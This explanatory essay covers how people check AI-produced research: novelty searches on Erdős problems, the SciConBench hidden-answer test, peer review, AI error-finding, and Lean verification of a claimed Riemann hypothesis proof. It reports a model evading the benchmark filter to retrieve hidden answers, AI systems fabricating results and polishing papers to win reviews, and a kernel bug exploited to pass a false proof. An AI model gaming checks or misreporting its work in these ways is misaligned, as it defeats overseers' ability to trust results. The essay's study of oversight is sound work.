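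A public example from October 2025 involves the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, which lists Paul Erdős's problems and marks which are open. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck posted that GPT-5 had "solved" one of them by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to a total of ten problems "listed as open". OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, restated this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", but the solutions were already in the literature, and he later deleted the post.

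Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had regurgitated answers from the internet as its own. That criticism fits Weil's post but not the work behind it. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to check the literature, and that it gave him a reference. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) likewise put these results in a chapter on literature search in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. The model had found papers that people had missed, which is what a novelty check requires.

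The mistake came from reading "open" as "unsolved". On Bloom's site, it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind research agent on all 700 problems then marked open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Mathematicians gave a definite grade to 200 of its answers and found 63 correct. Fifty of those solved a misread version of the problem. Of the other 13, nine had published solutions despite being marked open, and only four seemed new.

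The team had earlier counted nine new solutions. The number fell because they kept finding earlier work, not because of errors in the proofs, and they describe searching the literature as harder than checking the mathematics. One answer appeared as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised they had settled an Erdős problem. Another problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese contest. Searching for the wording of the problem would probably miss both. The agent may also have absorbed a published proof during training and reproduced it without credit, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They found no direct copying in its reasoning logs, but the logs can't rule out that it reproduced a proof from its training data.

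More recent figures show the same pattern. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts entries in a community record of AI work on Erdős problems. By the end of June 2026, the record listed about 85 results that AI systems had produced with little human help and with no comparable literature known beforehand. Someone later found comparable work for about 25 of them, nearly three in ten. The true share may be higher, since people are still looking. Even *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a curated collection of open research problems, had to drop a problem because its answer had already been published.

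This rate probably doesn't apply to famous problems. Many specialists know the literature on those and would recognise an old solution, whereas an obscure problem may have been solved in a paper that hardly anyone read. So a search that finds nothing is better evidence of novelty in a field with many specialists.

An earlier source weakens the system's claim to credit but gives the overseer a published argument to compare with the new one. If the search finds no earlier source, the claim is as hard to check as before, because a new claim can still be false.

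### Hiding the published answer

Synthesis was the weakest part of the Kosmos reports, and it is hard to test on new findings because nobody has the right answer. One solution is to use questions experts have already answered and hide the answers. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* by Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) does this with SciConBench, a set of more than 9,000 medical questions. Each comes from a Cochrane review, in which experts collect the studies on a question, assess their quality and write a conclusion.

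The AI agent can search the web and read the underlying studies, but a filter removes the review, pages that mention Cochrane and search results dated after the review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the filter by recalling a review's identification number and requesting the text from a medical database, so the team blocked that route. Princeton University's *SciConBench* dashboard adds newly published reviews every month, because a model can't have memorised a review that came out after its training.

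A second model splits the agent's conclusion into single facts and compares them with the review. Precision is the share of facts that the review supports, multiplied by the share that it does not contradict. A conclusion with ten facts, six supported and one contradicted, has a precision of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Recall is the share of the review's conclusions that the agent's conclusion covers, and the F1 score combines precision and recall.

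In the main test, on 268 recent reviews, the best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.508 when it could find the review and 0.337 when a filter hid it. Every other system in that test also did worse with the filter on, which suggests that much of the systems' apparent skill at synthesis was lookup. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 with the filter on. Depending on the system and setting, 44.8% to 84.0% of conclusions contradicted the review at least once.

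These scores somewhat understate the agents' performance. A true statement counts against an agent if the review doesn't include it, and two doctors who labelled a sample of facts agreed on only 69% of the precision labels. The filter also removes some harmless pages. Pasting in the review's own conclusions scores 0.95, but nobody measured how a second team of experts would score without seeing the review. It therefore isn't clear how far 0.411 is below human level.

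The errors are more informative. Jung and colleagues read 20 of the agents' logs and found failures of synthesis in 18 and failures to find or choose good sources in 6. Agents overstated evidence described as very uncertain in the studies, and some gave effect sizes that appeared in no source they had retrieved. No filter restricted OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians, but 50.8% of its conclusions still contradicted the review on at least one point. Checking only that the cited studies were real would miss most of these errors.

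Researchers can hide answers in other fields too. Bubeck and colleagues gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a mathematics paper. That version proved a property of a standard optimisation method for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how quickly the slope of the function being optimised can change. A later version, which the model did not see, extended the limit to 1.75/L. GPT-5 Pro gave a valid proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L. An overseer without the later version could have checked that proof, but would not have known that a better result was possible.

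### Where citation ranks among other checks

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank the ways of checking AI research in eight tiers. For each one, they ask whether passing the check guarantees that the claim is true, and how easily a system could pass without being right.

| Tier | Check | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof, checked by software | Theorem proving |
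| II | Running code against tests | Coding agents |
| III | Physical experiment or simulator | Automated laboratories |
| IV | Citation of a source | Literature reviews |
| V | Scores from a trained model or other stand-in for the goal | Automated research loops |
| VI | Expert judgement | Work shared by people and AI |
| VII | Agreement between AI agents, or system logs | Multi-agent systems |
| VIII | A model's own opinion | AI judges |

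Citation ranks below proof, execution and physical tests because it checks where a claim came from, not whether it is true. Running a program shows whether it returns the right output for a given input, but a citation shows only that a source exists and contains the evidence. Ding and colleagues give the example of an AI system that points to a real shadow on the lung in a chest X-ray but draws the wrong diagnosis from it. This gap between evidence and conclusion hardly matters for an ordinary recorded fact, because the source contains the claim itself, whereas the sources for a new finding contain only its premises.

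Parts of this order are debatable. Expert judgement ranks below citation because a persuasive system can mislead experts, but the value of their judgement depends largely on what they do. The scientists who reran Kosmos's analyses learned far more than they would have from checking its references.

Ding and colleagues apply the tiers to individual claims, since one paper can contain claims that have passed very different checks. They warn that the soundest part of a paper can "launder credibility" onto the rest. In the SOD2 report, a second analysis reproduced the statistics almost exactly, but the proposed miR-222 mechanism had no such support, and a reader might trust both equally. Good citations, which are easy to produce, can have the same effect. The remedy is to record which check each claim has passed, but developers often don't release enough for outsiders to do this. Of the 24 working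 systems in the survey, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or run logs needed to repeat a result, and 38% reported any check for novelty.

Meng and Pfister describe Google's Science One, a research system that ties every factual claim in its papers to a specific artefact, such as a retrieved paper, a line in an experiment log, a results table or the code that ran. Before the paper is finished, a verifier compares each claim with its artefact and tones down any claim that goes beyond it. For example, if the claim was that a method is faster in general but the log covered only one task, the verifier should narrow the claim to that task.

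The team then audited 75 papers by Science One and competing systems. They reran the code to see whether the scores matched, looked for solutions that cheated the scoring program, looked up every reference, and had AI judges compare the written method with the code. Science One had no invented references, all its scores matched, and it led on all four checks. Some competing systems' papers described elaborate algorithms when the code contained only a rule of thumb.

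Google designed both the system and the audit, so it's not surprising that Science One did well. The audited papers also came from five computing tasks that a program could score, which made it easy to connect a claim to a number. A causal claim about heart disease has no such number. Kosmos already links every statement in its reports to a paper or a piece of analysis code, and the scientists still rejected 8 of its 19 synthesis statements. A verifier like Science One's might have caught some of them, such as the inference from a one-point difference in brain fat. It would have to judge whether the evidence justified the conclusion, which is much harder than confirming that the evidence exists.

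## Can reviewers judge a new finding by reading about it?

An overseer who can't find a source for a new finding can still ask an expert to read the argument for it, as journals do in peer review. Someone trained in the field can often tell whether the method suits the question and whether the conclusion follows, even if they haven't seen the claim before.

A search engine is a poor substitute for this kind of training. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) showed this with *GPQA*, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant field answered about 65% correctly. Skilled non-experts, who had similar training in other fields, scored about 34%, although they could search the whole web and spent an average of over half an hour on each question. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. The question writers knew the answers,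 but the non-experts either couldn't find the right pages or couldn't combine the information in them.

Models have since overtaken both groups. GPT-4 scored 39% in the original tests. In November 2025, Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the experts had agreed. The benchmark is now of little use for ranking the best models, but many overseers are still in roughly the same position as its non-experts were in 2023. For example, when a biologist checks a model's answer to a hard physics question, the model is now more likely to be right than a physicist the biologist might ask for help. A new finding is even harder to judge because there is no answer key to check it against.

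### Ratings before and after the experiment

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well experts can judge a research idea before anyone has tried it. In an earlier study, specialists in language technology had rated ideas from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from human experts, without knowing which were which. For the new study, 43 researchers carried out a random selection of these ideas, 19 human and 24 AI-generated. They spent 103 hours each on average and wrote short papers about the results. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from, then read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews.

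| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas kept nearly the same ratings, except for a fall in the overall score. The AI ideas' ratings fell by between one and two points on all four measures, and on each they fell more than the human ideas' ratings by a statistically significant margin. The AI ideas finished below the human ones, but that gap wasn't significant when each project counted once. The study is therefore weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse, but much better evidence that experts had overrated them on paper.

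Poor execution probably doesn't explain the drop. The second group of reviewers gave the two sets of projects almost identical ratings for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. The researchers could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the core method. But the researchers working on AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours compared with 113, which may account for a little of the difference.

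A more likely explanation is that the first reviewers had to guess how well each method would work, while the second group could see the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives this explanation and uses the study as a worked example. It also describes how the AI system chose its ideas, by generating 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removing duplicates and ranking the rest in a tournament. Picking the most appealing few out of thousands favours ideas that look better than they are, and human reviewers may have been misled by some of the same qualities that the program ranked highly.

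The fall in novelty is harder to explain, since running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new. Perhaps the reviewers recognised familiar methods more easily once someone had spelled them out in code.

Si and colleagues offer little support for overseers using expert ratings to decide which ideas are worth testing. Ratings before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to become the less exciting projects. These correlations are uncertain because there were so few projects. Newer models may also propose better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but there is less reason to think that human reviewers have become better at predicting results.

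The second set of ratings also came from reading. Reviewers spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each review, and their reading was more informative because someone else had already done a hundred hours of work.

### Write-ups that claim too much

A finished paper should be easier to judge than a proposal if it reports its results fairly, but AI systems don't always do this. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated research, reports that even the best models still fabricate results under pressure, and that fluent papers can hide unsupported claims.

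A careful reader can catch some overclaiming without running any experiments, such as when an abstract claims a general improvement but the only experiment covers one small model. But if a paper compares a new battery material only with poor older ones, a reader who doesn't know that a much better material exists can't tell from the text how small the advance is.

The best judges of a result are often people who have already worked on the same question, because they know which alternatives to compare it with. When a finding is new to everyone, the overseer has to rely on reviewers who know less.

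Even a good reviewer can't detect some failures from the paper alone. Kong and colleagues point out that generated code can run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm. For example, a paper might describe a new way of choosing training examples and report a three-point gain, when the code actually chose the examples at random and the gain came from a longer training run. The description would still make sense, and the number might even be correct. Meng and Pfister's audit found real mismatches of this kind, but only by comparing the papers with their code.

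Reviewers also have less time for each paper. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) report that submissions to three leading AI conferences rose from 23,838 in 2023 to 45,354 in 2025, and they estimate about 74,000 for 2026. They also cite an analysis by the AI-detection company Pangram, which found that 21% of the reviews for one of these conferences were entirely AI-written, against the rules. An overseer who relies on peer review may therefore be relying on a model's reading without knowing it.

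### How well can AI systems find errors?

Openly using a model as a reviewer may be a good idea if the model finds real errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a test using scientific papers with known mistakes. The papers' own authors had acknowledged each mistake, or a retraction notice had described it. The best model in the original tests found only 21.1% of them. *The Verification Bottleneck* gives 21% as the share of errors current AI can find, but that figure is out of date, at least for mathematics.

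Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) was built for this job. It first divides a paper into sections of related material and gives the harder sections more computing time. Separate agents then review each section, with the whole paper available for reference. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google Search to catch invented papers or theorems.

Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 26 of SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, which contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%). PAT, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In one paper on dual Banach spaces, a type of abstract space, the single call accepted a false claim about certain maps between spaces. PAT constructed a counterexample that undermined the paper's main theorem.

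Part of the improvement from 21% to 90% comes from changes in the test. The full SPOT benchmark contains many duplicated figures and other visual errors, which the PAT test left out. SPOT's original grading also required a closer match to the recorded error, while the newer grader accepted any logically equivalent description. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than the benchmark, so its training data may include some of the retraction notices. The comparison between 16 and 26 is more reliable because it used the same papers and the same grader for both systems.

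Even a very good reader leaves some doubt about a paper in which it finds nothing wrong. Suppose that half of a batch of proofs contain a serious error, and that the reader never objects to a sound proof. If it catches 89.7% of the errors, the chance that a proof it passes is sound is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.103) ≈ 91%

With a reader that catches 55.2%, the figure is about 69%. With one that catches 21.1%, it is about 56%, hardly higher than before the reading. All three figures are probably too high for new work, because SPOT contains only errors that somebody eventually noticed, and a reader may do worse on errors that everyone has missed so far.

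The assumption that the reader never objects to a sound proof is also unrealistic. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that, on each reading of a paper, raises ten objections and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error. Ten readings would produce about a hundred objections, and a person might have to check all of them to find the one that matters. PAT coordinates its agents and filters their reports to avoid this, but it still sometimes objects to correct arguments because it has misunderstood them.

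Google gave authors access to an earlier version of PAT before they submitted papers to two conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). That version reviewed over 4,700 submissions in total.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| It found a substantial gap in the theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |
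| They ran new experiments because of it | – | 31% |
| They would use it again | 97% | 92.1% |

A gap counted as substantial if it took more than an hour to fix. One author described a simple bug that the team had missed for months and that forced them to change or add seven or eight pages. More than a third of the authors who replied did not describe the feedback as mostly factual, and those who replied may have been more satisfied than the rest. They tolerated this because they knew their papers well and could quickly dismiss a bad objection. An overseer who understands less than the author would find it much harder to do so.

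Compared with experts, AI reviewers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, according to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026). That is a reason to use both AI and human reviewers, since a technically correct paper may only repeat an old result.

### Masullo's draft proof

A much larger example is Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, which the mathematician Ravi Vakil published on 20 November 2026. It contains a proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends a famous conjecture about prime numbers to a wider family of functions. An AI-assisted proof, written in code that software could check, had been announced the same day, and Vakil released the human one about a year earlier than planned.

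Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that Masullo had used no AI and that Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, had been "looking closely at it for months" and had given extensive feedback. Vakil wrote that the proof was "so far looking good". About eight hours later, he added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, reported that Vakil thought Masullo would have to resolve these problems before mathematicians could accept the proof.

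The Chinese news agency 财联社 gave more detail in *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开* (2026). Readers using AI had questioned an important calculation and an inference elsewhere in the draft. The part meant for the final result contained only placeholder text, with no statement or proof of the main theorem. Masullo said he had finished the mathematics but still had to complete the writing. He also said the draft wasn't fit to circulate and that he had known it contained many errors.

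The evidence doesn't show that the models found in hours what an expert had missed for months. Conrad may have known about some of the same errors, since Masullo was still working through his comments, and "looking good" could describe a promising argument with repairable mistakes. A reader could spot the placeholder without AI. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the mathematician Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, wrote that several people had sent him AI analyses that pointed to serious errors. He didn't take them at face value because ChatGPT often makes serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. He still doubted the draft, mainly because of what he had heard about Masullo's earlier claims.

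A specialist needs months to read 940 pages of advanced number theory closely, but within a working day the models had produced specific objections for specialists to examine. Each objection is much easier to check than the whole proof. If a model flags a contradiction between a formula on one page and a definition on another, a specialist can compare the two. But someone would still have to check every step to show that the draft contains no serious error.

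### Why experiments are harder to judge than proofs

PAT and the readers of Masullo's draft had an advantage over the reviewers of research ideas, because a complete proof contains all the reasoning offered for its conclusion, apart from the earlier theorems it cites. A reader with enough time and skill can find any mistake in it. An experimental paper, by contrast, only describes what happened in the experiment. A reader can notice contradictory tables, an unfair comparison or a conclusion broader than the data, but can't detect a faulty instrument if every reported number looks normal, or tell that an untried method will fail.

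Reading can also become a weaker test as AI systems get better at writing. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the time and expertise needed to produce a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter. A well-written paper was therefore some evidence that its author knew the subject. That evidence is much weaker if an automated system can write such a paper for about $15, the cost Kong and colleagues give for papers by the AI Scientist.

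A system can also revise a paper until reviewers like it. Kong and colleagues describe one that raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight through repeated review and revision. Some of that gain may reflect better research, since the system also ran more than 20 experiments and removed unsupported claims. But readers can't tell from the score alone whether the research improved or only its presentation. If developers reward a system for good reviews, it may learn to improve whichever is easier to improve.

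Ma thinks better models alone won't solve the problem, partly because anyone who wants to flood journals with weak papers can keep using worse models. He also argues that automated checking is still weak, which looks dated for proofs, given PAT's results, but is a stronger argument for experiments. He proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. Reviewers would then spend less time reconstructing the argument and could examine one link at a time.

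This should make overclaiming easier to catch. In the hypothetical paper about choosing training examples, the blueprint would link the claimed benefit to a single experiment, and a reviewer could see that nobody had tested the method with training length held constant. But if the paper reported such a test and the code had run it incorrectly, the blueprint would look as convincing as if the test had been run correctly. Someone would have to inspect and rerun the code to find the error.

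## How is a proof checked when no human has read it?

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof if someone writes the proof in a precise enough language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls this a formal proof, meaning that software has checked it down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Writing one used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Nobody is likely to read a proof of that length, so confidence in it depends almost entirely on the software check.

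### How a proof assistant works

Software called a proof assistant checks the proof, and the most popular one among mathematicians is Lean. The author first writes a formal statement, which is the theorem's claim in Lean's language, without the proof. For example, a theorem might claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Its formal statement specifies that x is a real number, then gives the condition and the inequality.

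The proof then factors the polynomial as (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square can't be negative, and neither can x + 1 when x is at least −1, so their product can't be negative. Lean requires each of these steps to follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. Authors can build on a shared library called Mathlib, which contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, including the theorem that squares are never negative.

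Most of Lean's code helps people write proofs, and a mistake there does little harm. Only the kernel, a small program that checks the finished proof, has to be right. An AI system can therefore find a proof by any method, even guesswork, and an overseer doesn't need to trust the system or understand its reasoning. The kernel should reject any proof containing a step that doesn't follow.

Axioms are the statements that a proof may use without proving them. Lean's three standard axioms are general principles, such as the rule that one can always choose an element from a non-empty collection. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. An author could add "the Riemann hypothesis is true" as an axiom and then prove the hypothesis in one line, but the list would show the added axiom. It would also show any use of "sorry", the placeholder that authors put where a proof is missing.

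### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that mathematicians care about the hypothesis because, if true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

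On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions. The release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Alpöge had generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages but thought it too unreadable to post. Someone reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish it.

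Alpöge couldn't vouch for the proof from his own reading. He had chosen the general approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics. A literature search couldn't have verified the proof because no published document contained the argument, and ordinary peer review would have taken years. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day.

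They used four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted eight days earlier on his blog, Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement match the theorem? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

### The four checks on the Riemann proof

Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib rather than writing his own. Sutherland (2026) quotes it in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In this version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even integer. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no proper value there. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition.

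The published record is therefore still part of the check, because it defined what the proof had to establish even though it could not supply the proof. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof matched the official copies byte for byte, a very simple check against a source. Relying on Mathlib is also a risk, because the other three checks would still pass if Mathlib's definition were wrong. Here the definition is two lines long and uses standard notions, so a serious mistake would probably have been noticed.

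Compiling turns an author's code into a detailed proof that a kernel can check. For very large proofs, even compiling can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without errors on the day of its release, and dozens of other people soon reported the same result.

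Code that compiles may still prove something other than what the theorem's name suggests. For example, an author could redefine the zeta function as something trivial and then prove a theorem named "riemannHypothesis" about it. A tool called Comparator guards against this. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package site, a user supplies a list of permitted axioms and a trusted challenge file, which contains the statement with "sorry" in place of a proof. The tool then compares the challenge with the submitted solution. For the Riemann proof, the challenge file imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

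For the last check, volunteers exported the proof as a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes, which kept any malicious code in the original files from reaching the checkers. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, then checked the export. One called nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and one called con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The older version of con-leche that ships with Lean returned no verdict because it didn't support one type of definition in the proof, but the newer version accepted everything.

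*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors. Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, so a version of the AI that helped produce the proof also helped check it. This would be a serious weakness if the overseer had to take Claude's word for the result, but the files and logs are public, and anyone with a large enough computer can run the kernels without an AI.

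### When the formal statement is the wrong one

Few AI-written proofs have a statement as well established as this one. Buzzard uses two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a statement can go wrong. The claim is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. But zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false even though it compiles without errors.

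A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous than a false one, which causes little trouble in practice because nobody should be able to prove it. If the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only exponents divisible by 4, its proof would pass every later check but establish only a case that Fermat could prove in the seventeenth century.

Something similar happened with part of OpenAI's October 2026 release. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company announced a broad range of new results from an unreleased model. Counts of the release vary because people counted different things. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted the open problems, while Buzzard counted papers and theorems. Quanta Magazine's count of results comes from Torres.

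| Figure | What it counts | What is known about the Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| 372 | Open problems | 42% have a complete Lean proof |
| 377 | Results | – |
| 722 | Papers | About 45% come with some Lean code |
| 290 | Theorems with Lean code | For about 38, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem |

OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. The 38 or so mismatches are about 13% of the theorems with Lean code. One of the papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formal proofs were finished. But a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume that the check covered the conjecture.

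The existing formal proofs are still very valuable. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code, and Buzzard had no reason to think any of the remaining code would fail his tests. But by mid-November nobody had run those tests systematically, so most of the release had not received the scrutiny that the Riemann proof received in a day.

Finding the right statement is hardest when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new code, not counting any proof. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them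 carefully.

He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. This is a reasonable argument against some errors. If the definitions had left a group off the list, the statement would be false and a proof should be impossible. But the argument is much weaker against a definition that is too broad, because adding groups to the list would make the theorem easier to prove. Someone still has to read the 5,600 lines of definitions, although that is far less than the whole proof.

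### A valid Lean proof next to a wrong written one

Many formal proofs come with a paper, but the Lean code may not confirm the paper's argument, even though readers tend to assume it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. In one example, they gave ChatGPT a written proof about the polynomial from earlier, x³ − x² − x + 1. The proof factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that both factors are non-negative whenever x is at least −1.

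That proof has two errors. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the supposed factorisation gives −1. Also, x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. When asked to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles, ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

To translate a written proof into Lean, an AI system drafts a Lean version using the written one as a guide, checks whether it compiles, and revises it until it does. This process doesn't test whether the Lean proof follows the same reasoning as the written one. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from the written reasoning.

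Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Lemma 8.6 in the paper concerns recovering an unknown function from its rate of change in a fixed direction. It limits how large the function and its derivatives can be, given limits on the derivatives of the known rate of change. The paper's version requires control of four derivatives to bound the size of the function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, and its proof uses a slightly different calculation.

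The weaker result was enough for the final theorem, since the whole Lean proof compiled. But a mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound in other work can't rely on the Lean code to support it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's version is wrong, but they recommend giving the written proof the same peer review as any other. That seems right for anyone who wants to use its intermediate results.

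They also prove that, in general, translating mathematical text faithfully is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. This result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out carefully comparing one paper with one proof. In fact, ChatGPT found the extra derivative in three and a half minutes once they had directed it to the lemma.

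### Bugs in the kernel

All of this assumes the kernel works. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted it, but the proof was worthless because it exploited a bug. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the kernel dropped part of certain complicated definitions without checking it. An author could hide a meaningless expression there and use it to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

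Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but Kumar had used a week-old version with a different bug, which happened to make it accept the hidden expression. The Lean team published a fix within an hour of receiving a minimal example, and nanoda's bug had been fixed the week before. De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work, as long as users keep them up to date.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was less impressed by independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a kernel. He compared storing huge proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it breaks down too. De Moura's account, published two days later, contains a partial answer. A security-focused AI from OpenAI had since found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel,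 and nanoda caught all of them.

A second kernel helps more against honest mistakes than against deliberate cheating. If each of two kernels would miss an honest mistake one time in a thousand, and their flaws are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in a million. That calculation doesn't apply to an AI system searching for a way to cheat, because it can look for the rare combination that gets past both. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen any AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being told to. But the Collatz proof shows that such exploits are possible, and an overseer can't rule them out just because none has been seen yet.

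In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes Breitner's answer, con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. "Consistent" means that everything the kernel accepts can be interpreted in ordinary set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz proof. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still cause an error, so Breitner also had AI produce con-ron, a translation into the language Rust, which uses a different compiler.

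The checking is somewhat circular. Claude wrote both con-leche and the Riemann proof, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. This would be a good reason for doubt if con-leche had been the only checker. But two independent kernels that Claude did not write, nanoda and lean4lean, also accepted the Riemann proof.

A much shorter version is further evidence against a kernel bug. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. If the original had relied on a kernel bug, shortening it would probably have exposed the bug, as happened with the Collatz proof, which another programmer reduced to a small contradiction within three days. A bug is now a very unlikely explanation for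 the Riemann result.

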